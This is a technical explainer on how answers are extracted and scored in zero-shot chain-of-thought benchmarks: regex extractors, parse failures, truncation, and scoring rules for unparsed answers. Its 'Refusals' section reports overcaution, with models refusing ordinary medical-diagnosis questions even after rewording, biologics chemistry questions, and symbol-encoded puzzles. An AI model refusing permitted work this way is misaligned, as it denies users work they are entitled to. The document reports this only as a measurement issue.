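# Prompt changes that reduce unparseable answers in zero-shot chain-of-thought evaluation, and how they can change what is measured

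## How a zero-shot chain-of-thought score is produced

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. Many benchmarks let the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The set-up is zero-shot when the prompt contains no solved examples (a few-shot prompt has some). The model's response is prose, perhaps several paragraphs long, so a program has to find the final answer in it before marking it. When the program finds no answer, evaluators often reword the prompt.

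### From question to accuracy

Software known as a harness runs the whole process:

1. It takes a question from the dataset, together with the answer options (if there are any) and the key, meaning the correct answer.
2. It puts the question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a slot for the question. The template asks for reasoning and often carries a format instruction, which says how the model must write its final answer.
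3. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, until it stops or reaches a limit.
4. An extractor, which can be a short program or a second model, searches the response for the final answer.
5. The harness compares what the extractor found with the key.
6. It averages the marks over all questions.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, a paper on bias in multiple-choice testing, write this as a chain of functions. Without the parts that concern few-shot examples and option order, the predicted answer to question $k$ is

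$$\hat{a}_k = \mathcal{X}(f(\mathrm{PROMPT}(q_k)))$$

where $q_k$ is the question with its options, $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{X}$ is the extractor. Accuracy is the share of questions for which $\hat{a}_k$ equals the key. People quote the result as a fact about $f$, but the evaluator chose PROMPT and $\mathcal{X}$, and a different choice of either can give the same model a different score.

### The original method used two prompts

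Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They requested reasoning the same way for every task, by adding "Let's think step by step" after each question. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K.

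That sentence gets the model to reason but doesn't indicate how to state the final answer. Few-shot prompts avoid this problem because each solved example ends in a stock phrase, which the model tends to copy. Kojima and colleagues used no examples, so they called the model twice and had it do most of the answer extraction itself. The first prompt was the question plus the reasoning trigger. The second was the first prompt, the reasoning the model had just written, and an unfinished sentence for it to complete. The unfinished sentence was "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" for multiple choice and "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for arithmetic.

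Completions could still contain extra words or punctuation, so the last step was to apply a set of rules that the paper calls answer cleansing. For arithmetic, the program deleted commas and took the first number, so "probably 375 and 376" would count as 375. For multiple choice, it took the first capital letter that could be an option, and for yes-or-no questions, the first "yes" or "no".

Rules like these can extract an answer when the model has not really given one. When asked what would be necessary for getting in shape, the model completed the second prompt with "B, C, and D". The first-letter rule extracts B, which matches the answer key, so the response is scored as correct, although few human markers would give credit for choosing three of the five options.

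Kojima and colleagues ran their tests with an answer prompt fitted to each answer format and again with a plain "The answer is". The wording mattered a great deal on two yes-or-no tasks when the model answered without reasoning first. On StrategyQA, the model scored 12.7% after "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% after the plain prompt. Random guessing gets about half of such questions right, so ignorance is a poor explanation for 12.7%. The likeliest explanation is that most completions contained no "yes" or "no" for the rules to pick up, which is odd because the prompt spelled out the format. Coin Flip showed a similar gap, with scores of 12.8% and 53.8%. When the model reasoned first, the format-specific prompt did slightly better than the plain one, scoring 54.8% against 52.3% on StrategyQA and 91.4% against 87.8% on Coin Flip.

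The two-call design is still used. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran the original version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, with one call for the reasoning and another to put the result into the code format that the grader needed.

### One prompt and a pattern

Using a single call is simpler and became common. One prompt asks for the reasoning and specifies the closing words, which the extractor then looks for. A much-copied version comes from *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options each. Wang, Ma and colleagues told models to think step by step and then finish with "the answer is (X)", where X is a letter. Most of their runs were few-shot, with five solved examples, but the wording needs no examples. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps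 Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) has a zero-shot template that combines the MMLU-Pro instruction with Kojima's "Let's think step by step".

To find the closing words, the extractor uses a regular expression, a compact notation for a pattern of characters. A program moves the pattern along the text and reports where it fits. Nowak and colleagues quote the main pattern in the MMLU-Pro evaluation code:

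`answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`

The first part, `answer is` with a space after it, matches exactly those characters. Next, `\(?` matches an opening bracket if there is one. The question mark makes the bracket optional, and the backslash marks it as an actual bracket, because plain brackets have a special use in the notation. In `([A-J])`, the pattern inside the plain brackets matches one capital letter from A to J, and the program keeps that letter as the answer. The last part matches an optional closing bracket.

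So the program extracts H from both "The answer is (H)" and "the answer is H". It extracts nothing from "The correct choice is H". It also extracts nothing from "The answer is \*\*H\*\*", where the asterisks mark bold type, because the pattern allows only an optional bracket between the space and the letter. The pattern can also match when it should not. For example, the program extracts F from "The answer is Four".

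When this pattern finds nothing, Wang and colleagues try a second one, which looks for "Answer:" or "answer:" followed by a letter. Artificial Analysis uses a main pattern that matches "Answer: A", even in bold type, but not when the letter begins a longer word. It also has eight fallback patterns for other phrasings.

An extractor also needs a rule for responses that match its pattern more than once. Kojima's cleansing rules took the first match, which makes sense when the text begins right after "the answer is". In a single long response, the reasoning comes first and may contain an answer that the model later corrects, so Artificial Analysis takes the last match, as does *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*.

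Harnesses ask for different closing words. The template on EvalScope's *MMLU Pro* page is for the same benchmark but requires a last line of the form "ANSWER: [LETTER]". The built-in chain-of-thought template in *Prompt Formats*, part of the documentation for the open-source lm-evaluation-harness, asks for "The final answer is [answer]". These differences matter because the extractor has to match the prompt's wording. Neither of the two MMLU-Pro patterns matches "ANSWER: H", since both need most of the word "answer" in lower case, so they would extract nothing from a model that followed EvalScope's instruction exactly.

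MMLU-Pro is now mostly of historical interest as a ranking of the best models. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* page lists it as saturated and archived, with a top score of 92.38% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. But Artificial Analysis still uses the method of extracting answers with regular expressions on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on several other multiple-choice tests.

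### One question, three responses

One physics question printed in the MMLU-Pro paper is to find the angular magnification of a refracting telescope whose two converging lenses are 100 cm apart and whose eyepiece has a focal length of 20 cm. The ten options include 4 (H) and 5 (I). The two focal lengths must add up to the distance between the lenses, so the other lens has a focal length of 80 cm. The magnification is 80 divided by 20, or 4, so the correct answer is H.

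Suppose the extractor uses only the main MMLU-Pro pattern, and the harness marks a response wrong when the pattern does not fit. (The `pattern()` scorer on UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* page, from the documentation of the institute's Inspect harness, does exactly this.) Here are the endings of three invented responses:

| End of the response | Extractor returns | Intended answer | Strict mark | Lenient mark |
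|---|---|---|---|---|
| "80 / 20 = 4. The answer is (H)." | H | H | right | right |
| "80 / 20 = 4, so option H is correct." | nothing | H | wrong | right |
| "100 / 20 = 5. The answer is (I)." | I | I | wrong | wrong |

The second response is a parse failure because the extractor finds no answer in it. The parse rate is the share of responses in which the extractor finds an answer, here two out of three. Parse failures have several causes, including unexpected phrasing, as in this case, and truncation, when the response reaches the token limit before the answer.

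The intended answer is the one a careful human reader would take from the response, whatever its format. In the second response, that is clearly H. Some responses have no intended answer, and it is useful to distinguish these from responses that the extractor misread. Wang and colleagues made this distinction when expert annotators reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro. In 5% of them the model had selected no option, and in 1% it had chosen one in an unusual format that the script missed.

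The strict score is the share of questions whose extracted answer is correct, and it counts every parse failure as wrong. The lenient score is the share of questions whose intended answer is correct. If the three responses made up a whole test, the strict score would be 33% and the lenient score 67%, a difference due to wording rather than physics.

An extractor can also find an answer and the harness can still mark it wrongly, which is a matching error. Say the telescope question had no options and the key was "4". A response ending in "4.00" would then fail a comparison that goes character by character, even though the extractor had done its job. "The answer is Four" leads to a matching error in the multiple-choice version, because the program reads F, and option F is 50. Errors can also run in the model's favour, as with "B, C, and D" above. In general,

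strict score = lenient score − lost marks + undeserved marks

where lost marks are the share of questions with a correct intended answer that the harness marks wrong, and undeserved marks are the share it marks right without one.

Getting the lenient score exactly would take a careful reader for every response, so evaluators approximate it. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* passes a response to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whenever the regular expression fails. Other evaluators loosen the pattern. An example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring and Metrics* has a "strict-match" and a "flexible-match" rule that each produce a score, and the harness can compute both from one set of outputs. A flexible score can still differ from the lenient score, because a program extracts the answers and can make mistakes. For example, the "flexible-extract"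 pattern in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) accepts any bracketed letter from A to D, so it also matches a letter that the response mentions only to reject. On the telescope question, it would miss "option H" because the H has no brackets and is out of range.

A firmer format instruction might get the model to write "The answer is (H)" in the second response. The strict score would then rise because the harness could extract an answer that was already correct. But the model also generates its reasoning from the new prompt, so the instruction can change which answers it reaches and make them more or less accurate.

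## Why answers go unparsed, and how often

An extractor can fail to find an answer for several reasons, and a new prompt helps with only some of them. Take the telescope question again. Suppose the prompt now tells the model to conclude with "Final answer: X", and the extractor takes whatever follows "Final answer:" on the same line. These invented endings would all cause trouble:

| Cause | End of the response | Would a new prompt help? |
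|---|---|---|
| Missing or reworded marker | "So the final answer is H." | Usually |
| Unexpected markup | "\*\*Final answer\*\*: H" | Usually |
| Truncation | "The other focal length is therefore 100 −" | Only by shortening the response |
| Conflicting answers | "Final answer: H" and, two lines later, "Final answer: I" | Sometimes, by forcing a choice |
| Refusal | "I can't help with this question." | Rarely |
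| Irrelevant or repeating text | "the ratio of the ratio of the ratio of the" | Rarely |

### Markers and markup

The intended answer in the first two responses is H, but the extractor finds nothing in either. "So the final answer is H" has no colon after "answer", and the bold version has asterisks between "answer" and the colon. Format instructions are meant to prevent failures like these, and can specify the exact answer line and ask for plain text.

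Some models omit the final-answer line even when the prompt asks for it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, give an example from Llama-3 1B, a small open model. The prompt contained a passage on psychology, the question "What is the ISA?" and an instruction to conclude with "Final answer:". The model correctly explained in one long sentence that the ISA is Identity Structure Analysis, but never wrote "Final answer:". Similarly, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) examined failures on MATH, a set of competition problems where the model has to put its final answer in a box, and found that most came from responses with no boxed answer and few from the software that compares formulas.

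### Truncation

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, changing only the token limit. At 8 tokens, every response hit the limit and the model scored 0.08%. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses hit it and the score was 51.55%. At 512 tokens the figures were 3.0% and 92.04%, and at 1,024 tokens they were 0.2% and 93.18%. Someone who saw only the 256-token score would conclude that the model fails about half of these word problems, even though it can solve more than nine in ten.

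Truncation and parse failure overlap but are different. With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of the responses finished, yet the harness marked 51.55% correct, so at least one in ten was marked correct despite being unfinished. In each of these cases, either the model had already given its answer and was still writing, or the extractor happened to pick up the right number from the working.

Models that write a separate block of reasoning before the answer are especially likely to run out of tokens before answering. Verma found that Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode on and a total limit of 256 tokens, used all 256 on reasoning and never began its answer. Accuracy was 8.4%.

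A higher token limit fixes this. On a sample of 512 questions, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens changed 197 answers from marked wrong to marked right, and none from right to wrong. Raising it again to 4,096 changed seven answers out of 1,319 and did not improve accuracy. The average response grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, though Verma did not measure how long the rare very long responses became. A prompt that asks for brief reasoning would also fit more responses under a low limit, but it would change how the model works through the problem, which is what a reasoning benchmark is supposed to test.

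A better parser can't recover an answer that isn't in the output. *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models choose where to point a simulated electron microscope, dropped GPT-5 mini because nearly all its outputs failed to parse. Repairing the parser and rerunning the model left the failure rate near 100%, because most outputs were empty or cut off. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no parse failures in 150 episodes of the benchmark.

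### Conflicting answers and loops

When a response gives both H and I as its final answer, the result depends on whether the extractor takes the first match or the last. A careful reader might not find an intended answer.

Asking for exactly one answer will often produce one even where the model had not settled on an answer before, whereas fixing the colon only made an existing answer readable. The new answers may be correct, if only by luck, so asking for one answer can raise the lenient score as well as the strict one.

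Repetition is harder to fix because a model stuck in a loop never reaches the answer line, however clearly the prompt describes it. Loops usually run until the token limit, so a harness may log them as truncation. Raising the limit distinguishes loops from responses that were merely long, which will then finish.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives a rough idea of which responses a fairly good extractor still fails to parse. In a manual check of 500 responses, its parser handled 98.7%. Of the failures, 47% gave contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens with no clear marker, and 22% were pathological, such as one character repeated endlessly. Those percentages deserve little weight if they come from the same sample, since 1.3% of 500 is six or seven responses. The paper attributes all of these failures to the models, but the parser seems partly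 responsible for missing buried answers, which a patient reader could still find.

### Refusals

A model may also decline to answer, or its maker's safety filter may block the response before the model writes anything. Refusals used to be a minor problem on academic benchmarks, but they can now be the main reason for a missing answer.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals separately on eight medical benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of those in RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% on any of the four text benchmarks. The prompts asked for an answer without step-by-step reasoning, but that probably makes little difference, because every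 RareBench refusal contained no text.

The original RareBench prompt cast the model as a clinical decision support system. Okonkwo and colleagues removed that framing and reran the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer request, but the model still refused 1,011 of them (90.7%). Rewording recovered only about one case in eleven. The subject of the question mattered far more than the wording of the prompt. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, also found refusals concentrated by subject, with Fable 5's overwhelmingly on questions about biologics.

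What triggers a refusal can look arbitrary. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) includes questions on whether various compounds have a smell. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer when the compound was dangerous enough, as with the nerve agent tabun, and lost two marks that every other model family earned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more mildly on 28 questions about which smell receptors a compound activates, replying that it could not determine the answer. Telling the model to guess might well work on those questions, but with the same drawback as for conflicting answers.

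Some refusals are also correctly formatted. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, includes a test that removes the image a question depends on. GPT-5 models sometimes returned valid JSON, the format the harness expected, with an empty list of answers and a note that the figure was missing. A harness that checks only the format would count this as a success.

### Failure rates in 36 open models

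The broadest set of failure rates comes from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, whose main aim was to replace pattern matching with a small trained judge. They tested 36 open-weight models of 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. Six were multiple choice, four required an answer taken from a passage, and five were mathematics with free-form answers. They ran the models zero-shot, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Every prompt ended with a request for a "Final answer:" line, so the models could reason first but were not instructed to.

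These are the percentages of responses in which the extractor found no answer, for eight of the models:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 47.4 | 32.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.1 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.0 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 3.3 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 8.9 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 33.3 |
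| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.3 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 50.0 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 17.4 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 80.0 |

On MMLU-Pro, the extractor found no answer in 47.4% of Llama-3 3B's responses and in 1.3% of Gemma-3 27B's. Most of this gap is between model families, since Gemma-3 4B, which is close in size to the Llama model, failed only 3.3% of the time. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that larger models tend to make fewer formatting errors, but there are many exceptions. Llama-3 1B had a lower failure rate on MMLU-Pro (26.0%) than Llama-3 3B, and OLMo-3 32B had a much higher one on GPQA than OLMo-3 7B (22.3%). *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) found a similar spread between models of roughly equal size, with 16.4% of Nemotron-9B's outputs unparseable and almost none of Qwen2.5-7B's.

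Llama-3 70B has the oddest results. It is the largest Llama in the study and does well on multiple choice, yet its failure rate averages about 65% over the five free-form mathematics benchmarks. Truncation can't explain much of this. On MATH, 92.1% of its responses went unparsed, and more than three-quarters of those contained the correct answer. The model was evidently solving the problems but writing the answers in a form other than the one expected, perhaps one learned in training. A better-matched prompt could plausibly recover most of these answers.

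Unparsed answers on AIME, a competition for strong school students, seem to have a different cause. Almost every model had a high failure rate there, including models that followed the same instruction almost perfectly on GSM8K. AIME solutions are long, and a limit of 2,048 tokens leaves little room for them. Qwen-3 32B had 15 unparsed responses to the 30 questions from 2024, and only two of them contained a correct answer, which is consistent with truncation. Each contest has only 30 questions, so one response is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences between models are not meaningful.

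The rate of parsing failures is a poor measure of how many marks a model lost to them. All of Llama-3 1B's responses to the 2024 AIME went unparsed, but the model lost only one mark because it had solved only one of the problems.

### Parsed answers that still lose marks

To find out how many correct answers the pattern-matching scorer missed, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, judge every response as correct or incorrect regardless of format. Eleven people checked a sample of 3,212 verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them. The accuracy calculated from the judge's verdicts is therefore a decent estimate of the lenient score, and the accuracy from pattern matching is the strict score.

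The gap between the two has two parts. One is the share of questions where the extractor found nothing but the judge accepted the answer. The other covers responses where the extractor did find something, and it is a net figure: correct answers that the comparison rejected, set against wrong ones that it let through. Here are some of the results, in percentage points, averaged over each group of benchmarks:

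| Model and task | Strict minus lenient | From parse failures | From matching | Average change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |

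Qwen-3 32B loses 23.8 points on multiple choice, of which parse failures account for 0.5. An evaluator who looked only at the parse rate would see little wrong, yet the model drops almost 18 places in the ranking. Gemma-3 4B climbs six places with hardly any change in its own score, mainly because the scorer lowered its competitors' scores more. The judge's errors are too small to explain a 23-point loss, but they could easily explain a half-point difference.

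Extra text on the answer line most likely explains Qwen's loss. The extractor keeps everything after "Final answer:", and the multiple-choice comparison requires an exact match. "Final answer: H) 4" would yield "H) 4", which does not match "H". The paper gives a real mathematics example in which Falcon-3 7B correctly answered 45 but wrapped the number in LaTeX code for a box, and the scorer marked it wrong.

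Whether a response like this counts as a parse failure or a matching error depends partly on how the pattern is written. The MMLU-Pro pattern does not match a letter in bold type, so the result is a parse failure. The looser pattern here extracts the bold letter with its asterisks, which then fails the comparison with the correct answer. Switching from the first pattern to the second therefore raises the parse rate but not the score. A low parse failure rate does not show that the scoring is sound, and a prompt change that raises the parse rate may only have moved the errors to the comparison step.

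### Frontier models in 2026

Unparsed answers have almost disappeared for the leading commercial models when questions are short and the extractor is forgiving. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May on nine benchmarks, including questions from MMLU and GSM8K, and extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses. They used a series of patterns, then a language model to read the responses the patterns missed, so the tested models may have departed from the requested format more often than the 99.9% suggests. Patterns alone can also be enough, at least on easy questions. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* used four patterns in sequence, the last of which accepts any final number, and left under 0.1% of GSM8K responses unparsed.

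Models differ more in how often their answers go unparsed when the tasks are harder. In *ATLAS* (2025), a set of difficult science problems, truncation and broken JSON caused most extraction errors. OpenAI's o4-mini never hit the token limit and o3 hit it 1.58% of the time, but the rate varied widely across the other models.

Many answers still go unparsed on long tasks that require tools. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) chained up to 13 smaller problems into one prompt and let the models search the web and run code. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted 30 of these chains at their highest reasoning settings. Only 50 of the 90 responses contained an answer that the script could read. Formatting can't account for that many missing answers. Some runs stopped before giving an answer, and others reached a limit on tool calls. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused four very long problems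 that Swayne had encoded as strings of made-up symbols, presumably because they looked suspicious to a safety filter. Opus had the fewest readable answers of the three models, and all but one of those answers were correct, but 30 problems are too few to rank the models. Swayne suggests a sturdier harness that makes a model continue after it hits a limit.

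## How unparsed answers are scored

When the extractor finds no answer in a response, the evaluator must decide how to score it. The four common rules are to count it as wrong, leave it out of the average, assign it a random option, or ask the model again. The choice hardly matters when 1% of answers are unparsed, but at 10% it can reverse the order of two models.

### The rules in use

The simplest rule is to count unparsed answers as wrong, which produces the strict score. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) uses this rule for language models on small formal tasks such as adding binary numbers. Refusals, malformed JSON and responses that hit the token limit all score zero.

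*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) instead excluded unparsed answers. The study tested whether a run of earlier verdicts in a conversation shifts the next one, by asking 12 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. The parser found neither a yes nor a no in 7.09% of replies.

A single paper can use both rules. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) tests models on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, first as written and then with the correct option removed to see whether the models decline to choose. The paper counts a finished response with no readable option as wrong when calculating accuracy on the original questions, but excludes such responses when calculating the abstention rate on the altered ones. It excludes unfinished responses from both measures.

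Assigning a random option only works for multiple choice, where Nowak and colleagues describe it as the standard fallback. Their own protocol uses a less arbitrary fallback when its patterns find no answer: it takes the last sentence of the response and picks the option closest in meaning, as measured by a small language model. Every response therefore gets an answer, though Nowak and colleagues say the fallback was rarely used.

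When Claude Fable 5 refused RareBench questions, Okonkwo and colleagues asked again with a plainer prompt. An evaluator can retry by requesting a whole new response, as they did, or by showing the model its earlier reasoning and requesting only the final answer, as in Kojima's second call. The latter stays closer to the original response, but the model may guess if its reasoning broke off halfway.

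### What each rule assumes about the missing answers

Let $p$ be the parse rate, $a$ the accuracy among parsed responses, and $b$ the share of unparsed responses whose intended answer is correct. A response with no intended answer adds nothing to $b$. If the harness makes no matching errors, then

$$\text{strict score} = pa$$

$$\text{lenient score} = pa + (1-p)b$$

Finding $b$ takes a careful reader, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

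$$pa \le \text{lenient score} \le pa + (1-p)$$

These bounds differ by the failure rate, $1-p$. They hold regardless of what caused the failures, so they are a useful check on scores that depend on stronger assumptions.

Three of the four rules in effect set a value for $b$. Counting failures as wrong sets it to 0. Replacing each failure with a random option sets it to $1/k$ on average, where $k$ is the number of options. Dropping the failures gives a score of $a$, the same as setting $b = a$ in the lenient formula. This assumes, often generously, that the model is as accurate on the unparsed responses as on the rest.

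Retrying replaces the missing answers with new ones, and can give a different score from the other methods. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard. On the easy questions, a model's answers always parse and 90% are right. On the hard ones, half of its answers parse, and 40% of those are right. The strict score, which counts unparsed answers as wrong, is 55%. Dropping the unparsed answers gives 73.3%, because it removes only hard questions. Retrying until every answer parses gives 65%, if the later attempts are as accurate as the first parsed ones, because easy and hard questions then count equally again. But that score is for the model with retries, so someone who gets only one response per question will see worse results. If the retry uses a different prompt, the score also mixes results from two prompts in proportions that vary by model.

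Dropping unparsed answers also hides how much the parser matters. Kim and Jung rescored their results with a parser that accepted only the exact requested form, such as "Answer: A", instead of one that tolerated small variations. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 47.0% because the newly unparsed answers counted as wrong. Its abstention rate, which excludes unparsed answers, rose only from 47.8% to 50.6%.

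Kim and Jung also calculated abstention rates for only the questions that a model had originally answered correctly in all three runs. For GPT-4.1-nano, this rate rose from 54.5% to 65.3% with the strict parser because the set of questions changed. A question now qualified only if the model had also followed the format exactly in all three runs.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, abstained in 89.0% of its complete and readable responses to the altered questions, compared with 88.4% for GPT-5. But only 76.9% of Qwen's responses were complete and readable, compared with 99.55% of GPT-5's. Over all responses, Qwen's rate could be anywhere from 68.4% to 91.5%, while GPT-5's must be between about 88.0% and 88.5%, so the bounds don't show which model abstained more often. Kim and Jung warn readers to interpret Qwen's rate alongside its low rate of usable responses.

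### How the rule can decide a ranking

Two hypothetical models, X and Y, each answer 1,000 four-option questions. The extractor finds 900 answers from X, 630 of them correct, and 990 from Y, 660 of them correct.

| Treatment of failures | Value used for $b$ | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0 | 63.0% | 66.0% | Y |
| Random option (average) | 0.25 | 65.5% | 66.25% | Y |
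| Drop | 0.70 for X, 0.667 for Y | 70.0% | 66.7% | X |
| Bounds | 0 to 1 | 63.0–73.0% | 66.0–67.0% | Unclear |

The responses are the same in every row, but Y leads by three points under the first rule and X leads by slightly more than three under the third. The lead can change because the bounds on X's lenient score are ten points apart, and the bounds on Y's, which are within a point of each other, fall inside them.

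Reading X's 100 unparsed responses would probably settle the matter. If more than 40 of them contain a correct intended answer, X has the higher lenient score even if all ten of Y's unparsed answers are correct. If fewer than 30 do, Y has the higher score even if all ten of its own are wrong. Only between 30 and 40 does anyone need to read Y's failures too. (This ignores sampling error, which is about two points for the difference between two models on a test this size.)

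Assigning random options also adds noise. The table shows averages, but in any one run X's 100 guesses might produce 20 correct answers or 30. X would finish ahead of Y by chance in roughly one run in 25. An evaluator who wants this rule can avoid the noise by giving each failure a quarter of a mark instead of drawing a random letter.

### Dividing by the format-following rate

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, propose a way to estimate the lenient score without reading any responses. They distinguish the same two scores under other names: the strict score is their "systematic" score and the lenient score their "true" one. They reject filling in a default answer as "an incorrect practice", since the default may not be what the model answered. Instead, they divide the strict score by the share of responses that follow the required format:

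$$\text{estimated lenient score} = \frac{\text{strict score}}{\text{format-following rate}}$$

If the extractor reads exactly those responses that follow the format, the format-following rate is $p$ and the estimate is $pa/p = a$. This is the same number that an evaluator gets by dropping the failures. Its error is

$$a - \big(pa + (1-p)b\big) = (1-p)(a-b)$$

so it equals the lenient score only if $a = b$, or if there were no failures to begin with. For models X and Y it gives 70.0% and 66.7%, and it puts X ahead whatever the unparsed responses contain.

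The strict score also has an error, falling short of the lenient score by $(1-p)b$. It is closer to the lenient score than the estimate is when $b$ is less than half of $a$, meaning that the unparsed responses are less than half as accurate as the parsed ones. Otherwise the estimate is closer.

Do and colleagues recognise that their estimate is unreliable when few responses follow the format, and they give a minimum rate:

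$$p \ge \frac{1}{1 + n\left(\frac{\epsilon}{vs}\right)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $\epsilon$ is the margin of error the evaluator will accept, $s$ is the standard deviation of the marks among format-following responses, and $v$ is a statistical constant close to 2 for 95% confidence. The condition has the same form as the usual sample-size formula for a simple random sample from a finite population. It therefore treats the readable responses as a random sample of all the responses. If they were, $a$ and $b$ would be about equal.

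The threshold falls as the test grows. With a five-point margin and an accuracy near 50%, about 66% of responses must follow the format on a 200-question test, but only about 28% on a 1,000-question test. A larger test reduces sampling error, but not any systematic difference between the responses that parse and those that don't. At a parse rate of 28%, the bounds on the lenient score are 72 points apart. Do and colleagues classed 78.3% of their estimates as reliable under their condition. They needed the estimator to compare answer formats that models followed at very different rates, and a difference between $a$ and $b$ is most damaging in such comparisons.

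### Failures are not random

In Temkit's data, the failure rate depended heavily on the model. The parser could not read 28.4% of replies from Qwen3 30B or 22.3% of those from Claude Opus 4.6, and these two models account for about two-thirds of all failures. Both often wrote conditional answers, starting with phrases such as "This depends on", that contained no clear yes or no. DeepSeek V4 Flash had four unreadable replies out of 8,190.

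The failure rate also depended on the experimental condition. It was 9.71% when a model judged an item without an earlier conversation and between 6.29% and 7.38% when there was one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The study compares these conditions, so dropping the failures removes a larger share of the data from the condition without an earlier conversation.

To test how much the missing verdicts could matter, Temkit filled them all in the way that would most weaken the result, then the way that would most strengthen it. The measured effect, the average shift divided by its standard deviation, was $d = -0.17$, and the two extremes were $-0.025$ and $-0.32$. The effect stays negative in both cases, but the first removes about 85% of it. Temkit reasonably considers both extremes implausible, because each requires every missing verdict to lean the same way. Still, a failure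 rate of 7% is large compared with an average shift of about five percentage points.

Temkit shows that readable replies are a poor stand-in for a random sample. The hedged replies probably came mostly from borderline items, so dropping them would also have removed the kind of item on which Temkit found the strongest effect. Temkit cannot show directly that $a$ and $b$ differ, because it used a judging task and did not compare the accuracy of readable and unreadable replies.

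The results of Altabaa and colleagues bear more directly on $b$. They asked GPT-5, with medium reasoning effort, to add pairs of binary numbers of 8 to 128 digits. Between 3% and 25% of its responses ran out of tokens, depending on how the digits were laid out in the prompt. Most of these failures came at intermediate lengths, so for three of the four layouts accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers got longer. They included three solved examples in the prompts and requested JSON, so the test was not zero-shot, but running out of tokens affects the score in the same way.

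Most answers can be missing from one part of a test even when the overall parse rate is high. Dropping the truncated responses instead of counting them as wrong would have raised accuracy at some intermediate lengths by up to 58 percentage points. This gap equals $(1-p)a$, where $p$ is the fraction of responses that parsed and $a$ is the accuracy among them. Since $a$ cannot exceed 1, at least 58% of responses at the length with the largest gap must have run out of tokens, although the rate over all lengths was never above 25%.

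A response that stops before the JSON answer normally has no intended answer, so $b$ is at or near 0 however high $a$ is. For those responses, the strict score is about right and the estimate of Do and colleagues is least accurate. Only a rerun with a higher limit can show what GPT-5 would have scored with more tokens. In this paper, the choice of scoring rule changed none of the final grades, because a task's grade depended on whether a model could solve it at the greatest length.

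In the tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, $b$ was above 75% for Llama-3 70B on MATH but only about 13% for Qwen-3 32B on the 2024 AIME. A rule that sets $b$ to 0 therefore badly underrates Llama-3 70B on MATH, and no single default will suit every model and test.

### When the model is at fault

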